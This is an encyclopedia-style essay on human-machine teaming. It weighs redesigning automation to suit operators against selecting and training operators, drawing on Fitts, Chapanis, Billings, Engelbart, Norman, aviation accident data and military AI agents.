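# Fitting AI systems to their operators, or operators to their AI systems, in human-machine teams

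## Human-machine teams and how their performance is measured

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more automated systems whose actions together determine the result of a task. Examples include a pilot and an autopilot, a missile crew and its fire-control computer, and a doctor and a program that reads scans. The operator is the person who uses, supervises or can override the machine while it works.

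People and machines often fit each other badly. *Getting the right human-machine mix* (Collins, 2017) quotes the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who describes people as flexible and creative and machines as rigid and precise. He thinks the combination can work very well, as it does with a pocket calculator, but that it goes wrong when designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, who then have to stay alert for hours or repeat an operation with a machine's precision. When a team performs poorly for this reason, someone has to decide whether to change the machine or the people. Fitting the machine means changing a system's behaviour, controls, displays or authority to suit what people can do and expect. Fitting the operator means selecting, training, licensing or drilling people to suit the machine as it is.

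Two mottos, sixty years apart, express opposite sides of this choice. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Century of Progress Exposition*, the unofficial motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair was "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms." *World's Fairs 1933-1939* places the slogan in the fair's official guidebook, while the Chicago Public Library's *Century of Progress Records* gives a milder ending, "Man Adapts." Don Norman reverses the order in his motto, "People Propose, Science Studies, Technology Conforms." He used it in his 1993 book *Things That Make Us Smart* and offers it as a motto for the twenty-first century on his university home page, *Don Norman*.

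Engineers have usually both fitted machines to operators and fitted operators to machines. The American psychologist Paul Fitts helped to found human factors, a discipline that grew up around wartime studies of cockpits. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) lists his three main remedies for unreliable human performance as training, design and automation. Training changes the operator and design changes the machine. Automation takes a task away from the operator, but it usually gives the operator the new task of watching the machine.

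### From doing the task to supervising it

Under manual control, the operator works the controls directly and sees the result by eye or on an instrument. Under supervisory control, the machine does the task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, traces the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and a problem in space flight. A radio signal to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so a controller on the ground cannot steer it moment by moment. Sheridan proposed splitting control between the ground crew and the onboard computers. Systems with no delay now use the same split because computers have become good enough to handle the moment-to-moment control.

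In full automation, the machine acts without the operator. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) gives the example of driverless mining trucks that run day and night between a pickup point and a drop-off point. The trucks follow the same path so exactly that engineers have to program in some variation to keep the wheels from cutting ruts that make the road difficult for human drivers.

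Sheridan's ten-step scale describes the arrangements between these two ends. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 4 it suggests one action, at step 5 it carries out that action if the operator approves, and at step 6 it does so unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. From step 7 upwards the computer acts first and the operator learns of it afterwards, if at all. An operator who is distracted and does nothing therefore blocks the action at step 5 but allows it at step 6.

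A supervisor does a different kind of work from a manual operator. Sheridan divides it into five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result. Supervisors spend much of their time monitoring, which people do poorly. Cummings puts the limit of sustained attention at 20 to 30 minutes, and Hawley and colleagues report about half an hour even for highly motivated operators when little is happening on the screen. Designers sometimes try to keep operators attentive by making them keep a log, but people can write entries without taking in what they mean.

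Automation can also erode the awareness and skill that operators need to take over. A supervisor sees the process only through the computer, and so can more easily lose situational awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Manual skill fades with disuse. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) finds both concerns in a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by Fitts. Fitts and his co-authors advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, and predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some skill in flying by hand. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) uses the term "monitoring paradox" for the underlying difficulty, which is that organisations install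 automation because it does the task better than people, then ask people to check that it is doing the task well.

### Function allocation and Fitts's list

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to the person and which to the machine. The 1951 report contains the most famous attempt at it, a list of eleven statements about what people and the machines of the day each did better.

| People did better | Machines did better |
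|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
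| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Designers who follow the list literally can allocate tasks easily, by automating everything in the right-hand column and giving the operator everything in the left. Critics have objected to this on two main grounds.

One problem is that such a list goes out of date. Fitts and his colleagues expected this, and wrote that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) put the comparison to 2,948 people in 103 countries, who judged that machines had overtaken people at detection, perception and long-term memory. These are three of the six abilities in which the list had rated humans higher. The survey recorded opinions and did not test any machines, but de Winter and Dodou had already noted that machine learning brought inductive reasoning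 into computers. *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024) describes how fixed lists have gradually given way to dynamic allocation, in which a task can pass between person and machine during the work. This solves the problem only in part, because a system that hands tasks back and forth still needs some rule for deciding who is better placed to do them at a given moment.

The other objection would hold even if someone revised the list every year. Comparing a person and a machine item by item treats them as interchangeable, as if one could replace the other and leave everything else unchanged. Critics call this the substitution myth. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that designers should think of people and machines as complementary, not comparable. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation transforms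 the work people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, which a table of who does what does not show. They would replace the table with the question "How do we make them get along together?"

Hawley and colleagues describe a common design approach, which they credit to the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis, of giving the machine every function it can perform. The operator is left with the functions that were too hard or too expensive to automate. Each may be manageable on its own, but together they may not make sense as a job, and an operator who cannot see the logic of the job will struggle to take over in an emergency. A designer could not see this problem from the two columns.

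De Winter and Dodou still defend Fitts's list, although Fitts himself came to call the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading." They consider it a good theory of what gets automated, because engineers do hand routine work to machines and keep people for diagnosis and planning. They add that complementarity, though a sensible idea, does not tell an engineer whether to automate a particular function. They seem right, but a theory can accurately predict which tasks the machine will take over without predicting how well the operator will perform the rest.

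The advice that people and machines should make up for each other's weaknesses has outlasted its author's doubts. Begum and Aqlan (2025) found it still in circulation when they closely reviewed seventeen studies in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*. *The generative paradox* (2026) adds time, which the original columns left out. Today's division of labour affects what people will be able to understand, challenge and recover later, so the paper counts gains and losses in skill among the results of an allocation. On that view, an allocation that looks best this year may leave nobody able to do the work by hand in ten years.

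### Mental models and automation bias

To supervise a machine well, an operator needs a mental model of it, meaning an understanding of what the machine does, when it is reliable and how it fails. The model need not be technically deep, but it must be right about the cases in which the operator would have to act. A driver can use cruise control well without knowing how it regulates the throttle, so long as she knows that it holds a speed and does not steer.

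When operators misjudge how reliable a machine is, they tend to rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on it too much, even against contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a driver sees a stopped lorry ahead but waits for a warning that never comes. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong instruction or accepts a wrong output.

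Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office as a case of people trusting a machine over the evidence. A faulty accounting system showed money missing from branch accounts, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. Officials believed the system, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had independently turned to theft and fraud. The system was ordinary accounting software with no AI, so this bias does not depend on the machine seeming clever.

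Distrust can also do harm, when an operator overrides a system that was right. Urging operators to be more sceptical in order to reduce automation bias will lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones, unless they can also tell the two apart.

### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time, a machine alone 85%, and the two together 83%. The team achieves augmentation, which means it does better than the person alone, but not synergy, which would require it to do better than the machine alone as well.

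Suppose a person answers 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, a machine answers 85% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on 680 questions and both wrong on 30. Only the person will be right on 120, and only the machine on 170. If the team keeps the answers on which the two agree, its score depends on how it settles the 290 disagreements. A team that scores 83% has settled 150 of them correctly, or 52%, which is barely better than chance. Always siding with the machine would have settled 170 correctly, so the team needs more than 170 for synergy. A team that always knew whom to believe would score 97%.

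That ceiling depends heavily on the assumption that the person's and the machine's errors are independent. If the person also gets wrong every question the machine gets wrong, the person cannot correct any of the machine's errors, so synergy is impossible however well the two settle their disagreements.

Cummings sees the best chance of synergy in work such as route planning. An algorithm can search far more routes than a person, but it considers only the variables its designers included, and a person may know about an accident or a storm that they left out. Collins remarks that much storytelling about the future assumes the combination of human and machine will be greater than either alone. A meta-analysis of human-AI combinations now provides evidence on whether it usually is.

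The choice between the two standards depends on the alternative to the team. If the machine could lawfully and acceptably work alone, the operator in the example reduces the number of correct answers by 20 per thousand, and synergy is the right test. If a person has to make the decision anyway, as Hawley and colleagues think is necessary for launching nuclear missiles, the team should be compared with the unaided person, and augmentation is good enough.

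### Why safety needs a separate measure

Both standards, as stated so far, count every mistake equally. Suppose one team makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases, each causing one unit of harm. A second team makes 100 mistakes in as many cases, of which 99 cause one unit each and one causes 1,000. The second team is more accurate (99% against 98%) but does more than five times as much harm (1,099 units against 200). A trial would probably not reveal this, because if a catastrophe happens once in 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing none.

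The Patriot air defence missile shows the same pattern in the field. Hawley and colleagues recount that in both Gulf wars, Patriot successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. But it also misclassified some objects it was tracking, which led to what they call "an unacceptable number" of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in the second war. Counting only the missiles it stopped would have left out these attacks and made the system look excellent.

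Rare failures are also the ones for which a supervising operator is least prepared. Norman points out that automation tends to stop working when a task becomes too complex, often without warning, leaving the hardest cases to someone who has not been paying much attention. Average accuracy comes mostly from the easy cases, so it is weak evidence of how the team will perform when the automation fails. The 1951 report acknowledged that researchers can seldom measure safety directly and must rely on intermediate indices. Accuracy, speed and workload are all such indices, and a change to the machine or to the operator's training can improve any of them while making a disaster more likely.

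In a 2000 paper summarised by Hawley and colleagues, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would accept somewhat lower performance than full automation might in theory achieve, to keep a person actively involved. They would weigh the machine's reliability and the consequences of its failure before deciding how much to automate. The trade-off is worthwhile only if the operator can catch the rare failure, and an operator who has watched a quiet screen for an hour may well miss it.

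## The case for fitting the machine to the operator

People who favour changing the machine start from the fact that human abilities hardly change. A pilot today has much the same reach, reaction time and memory as a pilot of 1945, but a designer can move a lever or redraw a dial. If many people make the same mistake with the same lever, the lever's design is probably the cause, and replacing it protects everyone who uses the machine afterwards. Training protects only the people who receive it, so an organisation has to pay to train each newcomer, and what they learn fades without practice.

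Alphonse Chapanis and three colleagues made the economic case for this to naval engineering officers in the spring of 1947. In *Lectures on Men and Machines* (Chapanis, Garner and colleagues, 1947), they warn that a design engineer tends to imagine an operator as bright as himself and as familiar with the equipment. Few people can work the resulting machine, so the navy has to find those few and train them at length. They thought it far cheaper to design a machine "so that even a child can operate it", but gave no cost figures.

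Training is also a weak defence against slips, in which a person knows the right action and does something else. Time's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* describes a Pan American landing at Shannon after which the pilot ordered "Flaps up." The copilot had flown many hours in DC-4s, and he pulled the lever that raises the flaps in a DC-4. But he was in a Constellation, where the lever in that place controls the landing gear, and the aircraft dropped seven feet onto the runway.

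### Fitts and Jones on "pilot error"

During the Second World War the US Army Air Forces worked hard to select and train aircrew. Walter Grether, a psychologist who joined the Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field in 1945, recalls in *50 Years of Human Engineering* (Green, Self and Ellifritt, 1995) that this "was not enough." Pilot error accounted for about three-quarters of major accidents in the safety statistics. Investigators could seldom question the pilot afterwards, so they had to infer what the error was.

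Paul Fitts, who led the laboratory's new Psychology Branch, and Captain Richard Jones went instead to pilots who could still describe their mistakes. For *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947), their team interviewed fifty pilots one at a time, recording them on magnetic wire, and fifty more in groups of five to ten. They also collected 524 printed forms from serving and former pilots, of which 187 described an error with an instrument. They asked each pilot to describe in detail a mistake he had made, or had watched someone else make, in reading an instrument, detecting a signal or understanding instructions. All reports were anonymous, and Fitts and Jones accepted no second-hand stories. They sorted the resulting 270 errors by the psychological difficulty involved.

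| Difficulty | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several pointers, or a pointer and a rotating scale | 18% | Misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet |
| Reversing an indication | 17% | Steepening a bank while trying to level the wings |
| Misunderstanding a signal | 14% | Retracting the landing gear after misreading a hand signal |
| Seeing the markings | 14% | Failing to read a dirty or badly lit dial |
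| Telling instruments apart | 13% | Confusing the manifold pressure gauge with the tachometer |
| Noticing that an instrument has failed | 9% | Relying on a dead flight indicator |
| Interpreting a scale | 6% | Taking an "8" on the compass for 8 degrees instead of 80 |
| Resisting bodily illusions | 5% | Believing a sensation of tilt over the instruments |
| Remembering to check | 4% | Taking off without looking at the fuel gauge |

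Thirty-six pilots described misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, and most altimeter errors left the pilot thinking he was higher than he was. The altimeter covered about 40,000 feet in steps of 20, or 2,000 divisions. These were too many for one turn of a pointer on a dial less than three inches across, so the makers used three pointers. A pilot in a hurry could easily misread the thousands pointer. One B-29 pilot practising landings at night flew his whole approach 1,000 feet too low and struck an open field short of the runway. He bounced, kept flying speed and landed safely with a ruined nose wheel.

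First pilots made 125 of the errors and cadets made 48, so beginners did not account for most of them. Fitts and Jones concluded that proper design should eliminate most such errors once researchers knew much more about what people need from a display.

The study supports that conclusion less firmly than its fame suggests. Fitts and Jones started from the stated assumption that many pilot errors are due to the design of the instruments. They did not test alternative designs or measure how often pilots read the same dials correctly. The accounts they collected are good evidence of which mistakes experienced pilots make, but only weak evidence that redesigning the instruments would prevent them.

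Grether ran part of the missing test. He had pilots and college students read nine kinds of altitude display, and they read the one with a single pointer and a counter for the thousands very quickly and with almost no errors. A redesign may protect every later user, but only once a manufacturer adopts it, and the engineers responsible for altimeters kept the three-pointer dial for about twenty years because it was mechanically reliable. They changed it when air traffic control needed aircraft to transmit their altitude automatically.

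A parallel report by Fitts and Jones covered 460 errors in using controls. According to Walsh's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, they objected to the customary division of labour, in which engineers dealt with equipment failures while selection and training staff dealt with pilots' errors. They argued that many accidents result directly from how designers build equipment and where they place it. Nearly all the pilots, whatever their skill, reported sometimes making errors with the controls. *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper story from the period, gives figures for what is evidently the same study. In half the errors, the pilot operated the wrong control. Errors of adjustment and forgetting made up nearly a fifth each, and confusion between flaps and wheels accounted for one error in eight.

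Forty years later, Flach, Larish and Weinstein (1989), in *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error*, adapted the original questions to compare flying with driving and using computers. Drivers and computer users made very similar mistakes with controls, and the original categories fit these errors better than they fit instrument errors. This somewhat supports the view that human limits are stable, at least when people reach for controls.

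### Chapanis's levers

The confusion of flaps and wheels had come up during the war. Crews raise the flaps, wing surfaces that let an aircraft fly slowly, after landing. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) recounts that in 1943 the Air Forces asked Chapanis why crews of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s so often raised the wheels instead. He noticed that the two controls sat side by side and were nearly identical. On the C-47 they were apart and worked differently, and its copilots never made the mistake. His remedy was to attach a small rubber-tyred wheel to the landing-gear control and a wedge to the flap control. Psychologists call this shape coding, and it lets a pilot identify a control by touch. Chapanis and his co-lecturers cite a study in which people could distinguish at least ten shapes through flying gloves.

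Roscoe writes that crews of the modified aircraft "stopped retracting their wheels after landing." Walsh writes that the confusion was "virtually eliminated", and Hall, in *Pilot Error, Chapanis and The Shape of Things to Come*, writes that accidents fell "to zero overnight." None of them gives a count of accidents before or after the change. Roscoe wrote largely from recollection and correspondence, and Hall lists Roscoe among his sources.

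There are reasons to doubt the stronger versions. In 1947 Chapanis and colleagues still quoted "I reached for my flaps and got my wheels" as a phrase that naval officers would know, and added that some aircraft had the two controls close together and hard to tell apart. Their discussion of control design does not mention a wartime cure. In an online forum thread, *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, a contributor working from Boeing's drawings reports that every B-17 from the E model onwards left the factory with a guard on the landing-gear switch. This is weak evidence, but if it is correct, many B-17 crews already had a different protection against the same slip. Grether's more modest claim is easier to believe. He credits shape coding and standard control positions together with having "largely eliminated" wrong-control errors in later aircraft, though he gives no figures either.

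The best figures come from two aircraft that lacked these improvements. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed every accident between 1975 and 1978 in which a pilot had inadvertently retracted the landing gear. *Safety Recommendation(s) A-80-56 through -58* (NTSB, 1980) reports that the Beech Bonanza made up about 30% of light single-engined aircraft with retractable gear but had 16 of the 24 accidents in that class. The Beech Baron made up 16% of light twins but had 21 of their 39 accidents. Per aircraft in service, the Bonanza's accident rate was about 4.7 times that of the other singles, and the Baron's was about six times that of the other twins.

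Both types lacked adequate shape coding and a guard on the gear control, and had the two controls in non-standard places. The bar carrying the control wheels also obstructed the pilot's view and reach. The comparison counts aircraft, not landings, and because the faults occurred together, it can't show which mattered most. Even so, gaps this large are hard to explain by the pilots alone. The other 26 accidents involved different types, so pilots still made the mistake in those aircraft too.

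### Removing the hazard first

Safety engineers apply the same reasoning to hazards in general, in a ranking often called the hierarchy of controls. They prefer to remove a hazard, and failing that, to substitute something less dangerous or add a physical safeguard. Warnings come next, followed by procedures, training and protective equipment. Fixed landing gear, for example, removes the hazard of a pilot retracting the wheels by mistake. On an aircraft with retractable gear, a switch that blocks retraction while the aircraft's weight is on its wheels is a safeguard, a horn is a warning, and teaching pilots to look at the lever before moving it is training. Lower-ranked measures depend more on people noticing, remembering and acting correctly every time.

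The NTSB followed this order in 1980. It asked the regulator to require standard control positions and a guard on new Bonanzas and Barons, a guard on existing aircraft that lacked the standard layout, and a wheel-shaped knob on pre-1963 Bonanzas. None of the three recommendations concerned training. The summary of the investigation, *Design-Induced Landing Gear Retraction Accidents*, calls the remedies inexpensive.

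The ranking rests more on this reasoning than on direct tests, though some of the aviation evidence fits it. In six of the 270 instrument errors, pilots overlooked a warning light or horn or mistook one warning for another, as one would expect if warnings rely on attention. In the Beech figures, cockpits with more design faults had more accidents, but this does not show that a new lever would have prevented more accidents than the same money spent on training. To find out, someone would have to give one group of pilots the lever and another the training, and count their errors for several years. The pilots' association AOPA says Baron pilots have nearly five times the usual risk of moving the gear at the wrong time, and it describes the problem as one of both training and design.

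Safeguards can fail too. *Beech Bonanza C35, N60256, 28 January 2005*, a British accident report, describes a pilot who landed at Southend in a gusty wind and selected gear up instead of flaps. The aircraft had a safety switch to prevent retraction on the ground, and the switch worked when investigators tested it. The pilot thought he might have moved the lever earlier than he remembered, while the aircraft still had flying speed.

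### Human-centred automation

An automated system can change what it is doing without anyone touching it, unlike a lever, which stays where the pilot leaves it. The NASA scientist Charles Billings addressed this with principles for what he called human-centred automation. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) gives his 1991 definition, under which such automation cooperates with the people operating it to achieve goals that someone has spelled out.

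Billings argued that the pilot must be in command because the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight. To command effectively, the pilot has to be involved, and to be involved, the pilot has to be informed. The pilot must therefore be able to monitor the automation, so the automation has to behave predictably. Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilot, since people make mistakes too, and he wanted each to have information about the other's intentions. Finally, he argued that designers should automate a function only when they have a good reason, not just because they can.

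Later research on cockpits supports his emphasis on cooperation. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* proposes that the problems of automated flight decks come from poor coordination between crew and automation, as an alternative to blaming too much automation or human error. It reports similar patterns among doctors using computer-based systems in critical care. The psychologists Nadine Sarter and David Woods, whose work the National Research Council summarises, trace part of the trouble to systems that act for long periods on little instruction and give few signs of what they are doing.

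The principles can conflict. If the automation detects that the pilot is making a dangerous mistake, preventing the mistake means taking command away from the pilot. Airbus and Boeing have resolved this conflict differently. Roscoe leans towards letting the automation intervene. He argues that people are forgetful and poor at keeping watch, so automation should protect them from rash decisions and blunders.

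### Designing AI around its users

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021) lists four conditions for a team of people and AI to do better than either alone. People must be able to understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. A designer can work on each of these without retraining the operators.

Natural-language control is meant to spare operators from learning a command language. An operator can simply type "keep the drones away from the airfield." But that instruction doesn't specify how far away or for how long, and a system that fills in those details without telling the operator may do something the operator didn't intend. Designers can reduce this risk by having the system display its interpretation and wait for approval, though this makes it slower.

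Showing the machine's uncertainty helps people decide when to accept its answers. In the earlier example, the machine gets 850 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right and the operator gets 800. Suppose the machine marks 200 of its answers as doubtful, and is right on 100 of those and 750 of the other 800. An operator who accepts the confident answers and decides the doubtful ones herself, with her usual 80% accuracy, will get 750 + 160 = 910 right, more than either would alone. If she too can only guess on the doubtful questions, the team scores 850, the same as the machine alone. The benefit depends on the stated confidence matching the machine's actual accuracy. A later version of the system can also reduce it by failing where users had learned to trust the system, and preventing that may mean giving up some accuracy.

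Workload-adaptive automation changes how much the machine does according to how busy the operator is. The system estimates workload from the number of tasks waiting, the operator's delays and errors, or bodily signals such as heart rate. When the estimate passes a threshold, the machine takes over some of the work, then returns it when the workload falls. An air traffic controller might space aircraft by hand when handling six but receive suggested spacings when handling fifteen. This is meant to avoid both overload and the long idle periods in which attention lapses.

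If the machine takes over a task and hands it back at the same workload threshold, the task could pass back and forth every few seconds whenever the workload hovers near that level. Designers can prevent this by setting the threshold for taking over higher than the one for handing back. A harder problem is that the machine takes over when the operator is busiest, and so least likely to notice that her job has changed. Billings's demand for predictability counts against any such change that the operator has not chosen or clearly seen.

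US Army Cyber Command is fitting AI agents to its existing organisation. TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control* (2026) reports that the command trains every agent for one of the work roles its personnel hold, such as developer, data engineer or host analyst. An agent must qualify for its job before it joins a mission, and when it makes an error, staff correct its approach and give it more training. Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026) reports that in October 2026 people still supervised all of the agents' work, while a governance board decided which tasks an agent might later do alone.

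Colleagues already know what a host analyst does, so they have a mental model of an agent qualified as one. That model may mislead them, because people who qualify can be expected to have common sense that the exam doesn't test, while an agent that qualifies may fail in ways no human analyst would.

Its speed also makes supervision harder. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that an agent finished in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. If checking the work takes even a tenth as long as doing it by hand, a reviewer needs more than twelve working days to check what the agent produced in two. Eubank gave no error rates, so his example doesn't show how well the teams perform.

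### Situations that designers do not foresee

The main objection to relying on design is that, as the National Research Council argues, neither automation nor its designer can foresee all possibilities in a complex environment, so the system will sometimes need the operator's experience and judgment. If so, every design depends on the operator having some skill, whether or not the designer has specified it.

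Advocates of design can reply, in part, that many of their improvements do not depend on predicting the emergency. A pilot who can find the right lever by touch or see what the autopilot is doing is better off in any crisis, including one that nobody imagined. The reply is weaker where the machine makes the decision itself, because it then acts on its designer's assumptions about the situation. When those are wrong, the operator has to recognise it and know what to do instead. A clear display makes this easier, but it cannot replace knowledge of flying or medicine.

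The founders of the approach did not think that design made training unnecessary. Fitts and Jones recommended that the Air Force's medical, training and flight-safety chiefs review their findings on instruments for lessons about selecting and training pilots. Roscoe believes that design can make the largest and most abrupt improvements, but concedes that operations managers can change selection and training more readily. They rarely control the design of the equipment they operate. The Bonanza and Baron panels were 35 years old when the NTSB criticised them, and federal rules still allowed Beech to build the aircraft under their original certificates. Meanwhile, the pilots who flew them had to learn to be careful with the levers.

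## The case for fitting the operator to the machine

People who favour changing the operator start from the fact that people can learn. The levers in a cockpit are fixed, but a pilot can master several cockpits in one career. Advocates also point out that some of the most powerful tools people have, such as writing, the violin and the aircraft, take months or years to master. They argue that a designer who insists on machines that even a child could operate, as Chapanis and his colleagues wanted, limits what an expert can do.

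### Engelbart's trained person

The engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a theory of this kind in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He observed that people rarely tackle a complicated problem with their inborn abilities alone. They also rely on artefacts (physical tools), language (which gives them concepts to think with) and methods for organising the work. Training gives them the skill to benefit from all three. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole combination of trained person, tools, language and methods, which he abbreviated to H-LAM/T.

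His reason was that skills build on one another. Writing a memo includes planning, composing and typing, and each of these consists of smaller skills. He imagined a typewriter with a pencil-like reader that could copy any line the user swept it over, so a writer could quickly assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones. A writer who worked as before would save a little typing, but the larger gain, a better way of thinking a problem through, would depend on learning to write down thoughts in any order and sort them afterwards.

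Engelbart wrote that some projects would have to rule out extensive retraining, while others might allow years of it. He also fastened a pencil to a brick to show how much the tool matters. Writing with it was slower, less precise and tiring for the arm. Practice would strengthen the arm, but nobody would expect even a trained user to keep up with someone using an ordinary pencil. His theory therefore supports redesigning tools as well as training people, and he differs from Chapanis mainly over how much learning a designer may ask for. In a shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he called the framework rudimentary and tentative.

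He later explained the idea by comparing a bicycle with a tricycle. In a conversation quoted in Traction Software's *Tricycles vs. Training Wheels*, he called the bicycle "very unnatural and very hard to learn compared to a tricycle", yet it had replaced the tricycle for everyone over five. He thought the computer industry had stopped at the tricycle. Computerworld's *high performance gui* reports a 2004 talk in which he said that the one-size-fits-all graphical interface had crippled the effort to extend human abilities. The design programme 99% Invisible fairly counters that without simple products, most people might have been too intimidated to start.

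*How Doug Engelbart taught kids to ride a bike (without training wheels)*, from the institute named after him, describes how he walked alongside the child, holding the bicycle loosely and letting it wobble. A child learns to steer by feeling the bicycle tilt and correcting it, and training wheels stop it from tilting. Similarly, an automated aid that prevents every error could also prevent the operator from learning to correct errors.

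### Norman on adapting to tools

In *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* (2005), an essay for the magazine *Interactions*, Don Norman wrote that many successful devices required that "people adapt to the tools." This was nearly the reverse of his 1993 motto, which ended with "Technology Conforms." People eat by the clock, whether or not they are hungry. They spend years learning to write. Drivers all over the world learn roughly the same controls, although nobody designed them from systematic studies of drivers.

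Norman thinks such tools succeed because their makers understood the activity thoroughly and made the tool's logic clear. A violin takes years to learn, but the player can see and hear how the strings produce the sounds. He therefore wanted designers to study activities more and individual users less. Users change as they gain skill, so an interface that suits beginners soon stops suiting them. Designers who grant every user's request also end up with software that is harder for everyone to use. He challenged readers to name one major technology that had come from human-centred methods.

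He had changed his mind less than the title suggests. In a follow-up, *HCD harmful?*, he denied that his advice had changed, and urged designers to work out what a person will need when something goes wrong. In the original essay, he also accepted that human-centred methods reduce errors and speed up learning.

His explanation for the violin's success does not apply to the landing-gear lever. A violinist hears each wrong note immediately, does no harm by playing it, and can try again thousands of times. A pilot who reaches for the wrong lever may find out only when the aircraft drops onto the runway. People adapt well to a difficult tool when feedback is quick and mistakes are harmless, which is not the case with many safety-critical machines.

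### The hard tools that people forget

Norman's examples are all tools that lasted, so they are poor evidence about whether tools that are hard to learn are more likely to prove useful. Suppose inventors produce 200 tools that are hard to learn and 200 that are easy, and 20 of the hard tools and 60 of the easy ones prove useful enough to survive. A historian who looks only at the surviving hard tools will find 20 impressive examples and may not notice that the easy tools succeeded three times as often.

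Norman conceded that plenty of bad designs counted against his position, but added that many of them were profitable. *should human be privileged in design* (2011), a reply on a design blog, explains that profit proves little because people who have never seen a better product may assume that theirs is as good as it gets. The examples also leave out the people who gave up. Audiences hear the violinists who persisted, and even among them, Norman notes, strain injuries are common, as they are among pianists. An army that needs most of its recruits to operate a machine cannot ignore the ones who fail. Even the car only partly supports the case, because its makers tried tillers, rods and various pedals before they settled on the present controls.

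Sarkar (2023) makes a better argument in *Should Computers Be Easy To Use?*, explaining how difficulty could raise the limit on what an expert can do. His example is algebra. Mathematicians once wrote equations as ordinary sentences, which any literate person could read. Symbols took effort to learn, but they let people rearrange equations in ways that sentences did not. He argues that the software market works against such tools because buyers judge a product within minutes and choose the one that looks easy. He limits his argument to complex software that people use intensively for years, such as spreadsheets and design programs.

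He also argues that learning is worthwhile only if what users learn stays useful, and they cannot tell whether it will when a company can change its software at any time. Suppose an easy tool lets anyone finish 10 jobs a day from the start. A hard one takes 60 working days to learn, during which the learner finishes nothing, and then allows 15 jobs a day. The learner catches up on day 180, when both users have finished 1,800 jobs. If the maker redesigns the hard tool every 120 days and everyone has to start again, its users finish 900 jobs in each cycle, compared with 1,200 with the easy tool. Long training therefore suits an aircraft that stays much the same for decades better than an AI service that changes every few months.

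### What operator training consists of

Organisations that fit operators to machines usually begin by selecting people for aptitude. *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment* traces the practice in American military aviation to the First World War, when human error turned out to cause many pilot casualties. Training costs rose in the Second World War because many pilots had to be trained quickly, so the military became willing to pay for bulky testing apparatus. One popular test, the Mashburn "complex coordination" task, required candidates to move their limbs much as they would to work an aircraft's stick and rudder. Selection is still lengthy and expensive, according to *Improving the pilot selection process by using eye-tracking tools*. It also needs more applicants than places, so it is of little use for a product sold to every driver or installed in every office.

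Some of what selection tests measure is learned. In *The Role of General and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Predicting Performance*, prior knowledge of aviation strongly predicted the performance of US Air Force pilots and air battle managers, but not of navigators. This fits the view that people are adaptable, although applicants who know more about aviation may simply be keener. In *Assessment of the psychomotor fitness level of cadet pilots*, cadets scored higher on a coordination test after six months of flight training. This is weak evidence, because the study had no control group and the cadets may have improved just by taking the test twice. Researchers also rarely measure performance in real flight. *A systematic narrative review of the involvement of executive functions* covers twelve studies of abilities such as planning and switching between tasks in a total of 856 pilots, and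 ten of the studies measured flying in a simulator.

The people selected then need to learn how the system fails. A pilot should know which sensor the autopilot relies on, what the display looks like when that sensor freezes, and which other instrument will reveal the problem. Some of the pilots Fitts and Jones interviewed had trusted a dead flight indicator, and a habit of comparing instruments would have helped them. But instructors, like designers, can prepare only for the failures they know about.

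Operators also practise with realistic faults, because knowing about a fault is different from handling it under pressure. If a system fails once in 10,000 cases and an operator handles 50 cases a day, she will see a failure about once every 200 working days. A simulator can give her ten in an afternoon. But a trainee who expects a fault watches far more closely than she would on an ordinary shift. To make the practice realistic, instructors have to hide a few faults in long, uneventful sessions, which takes expensive simulator time.

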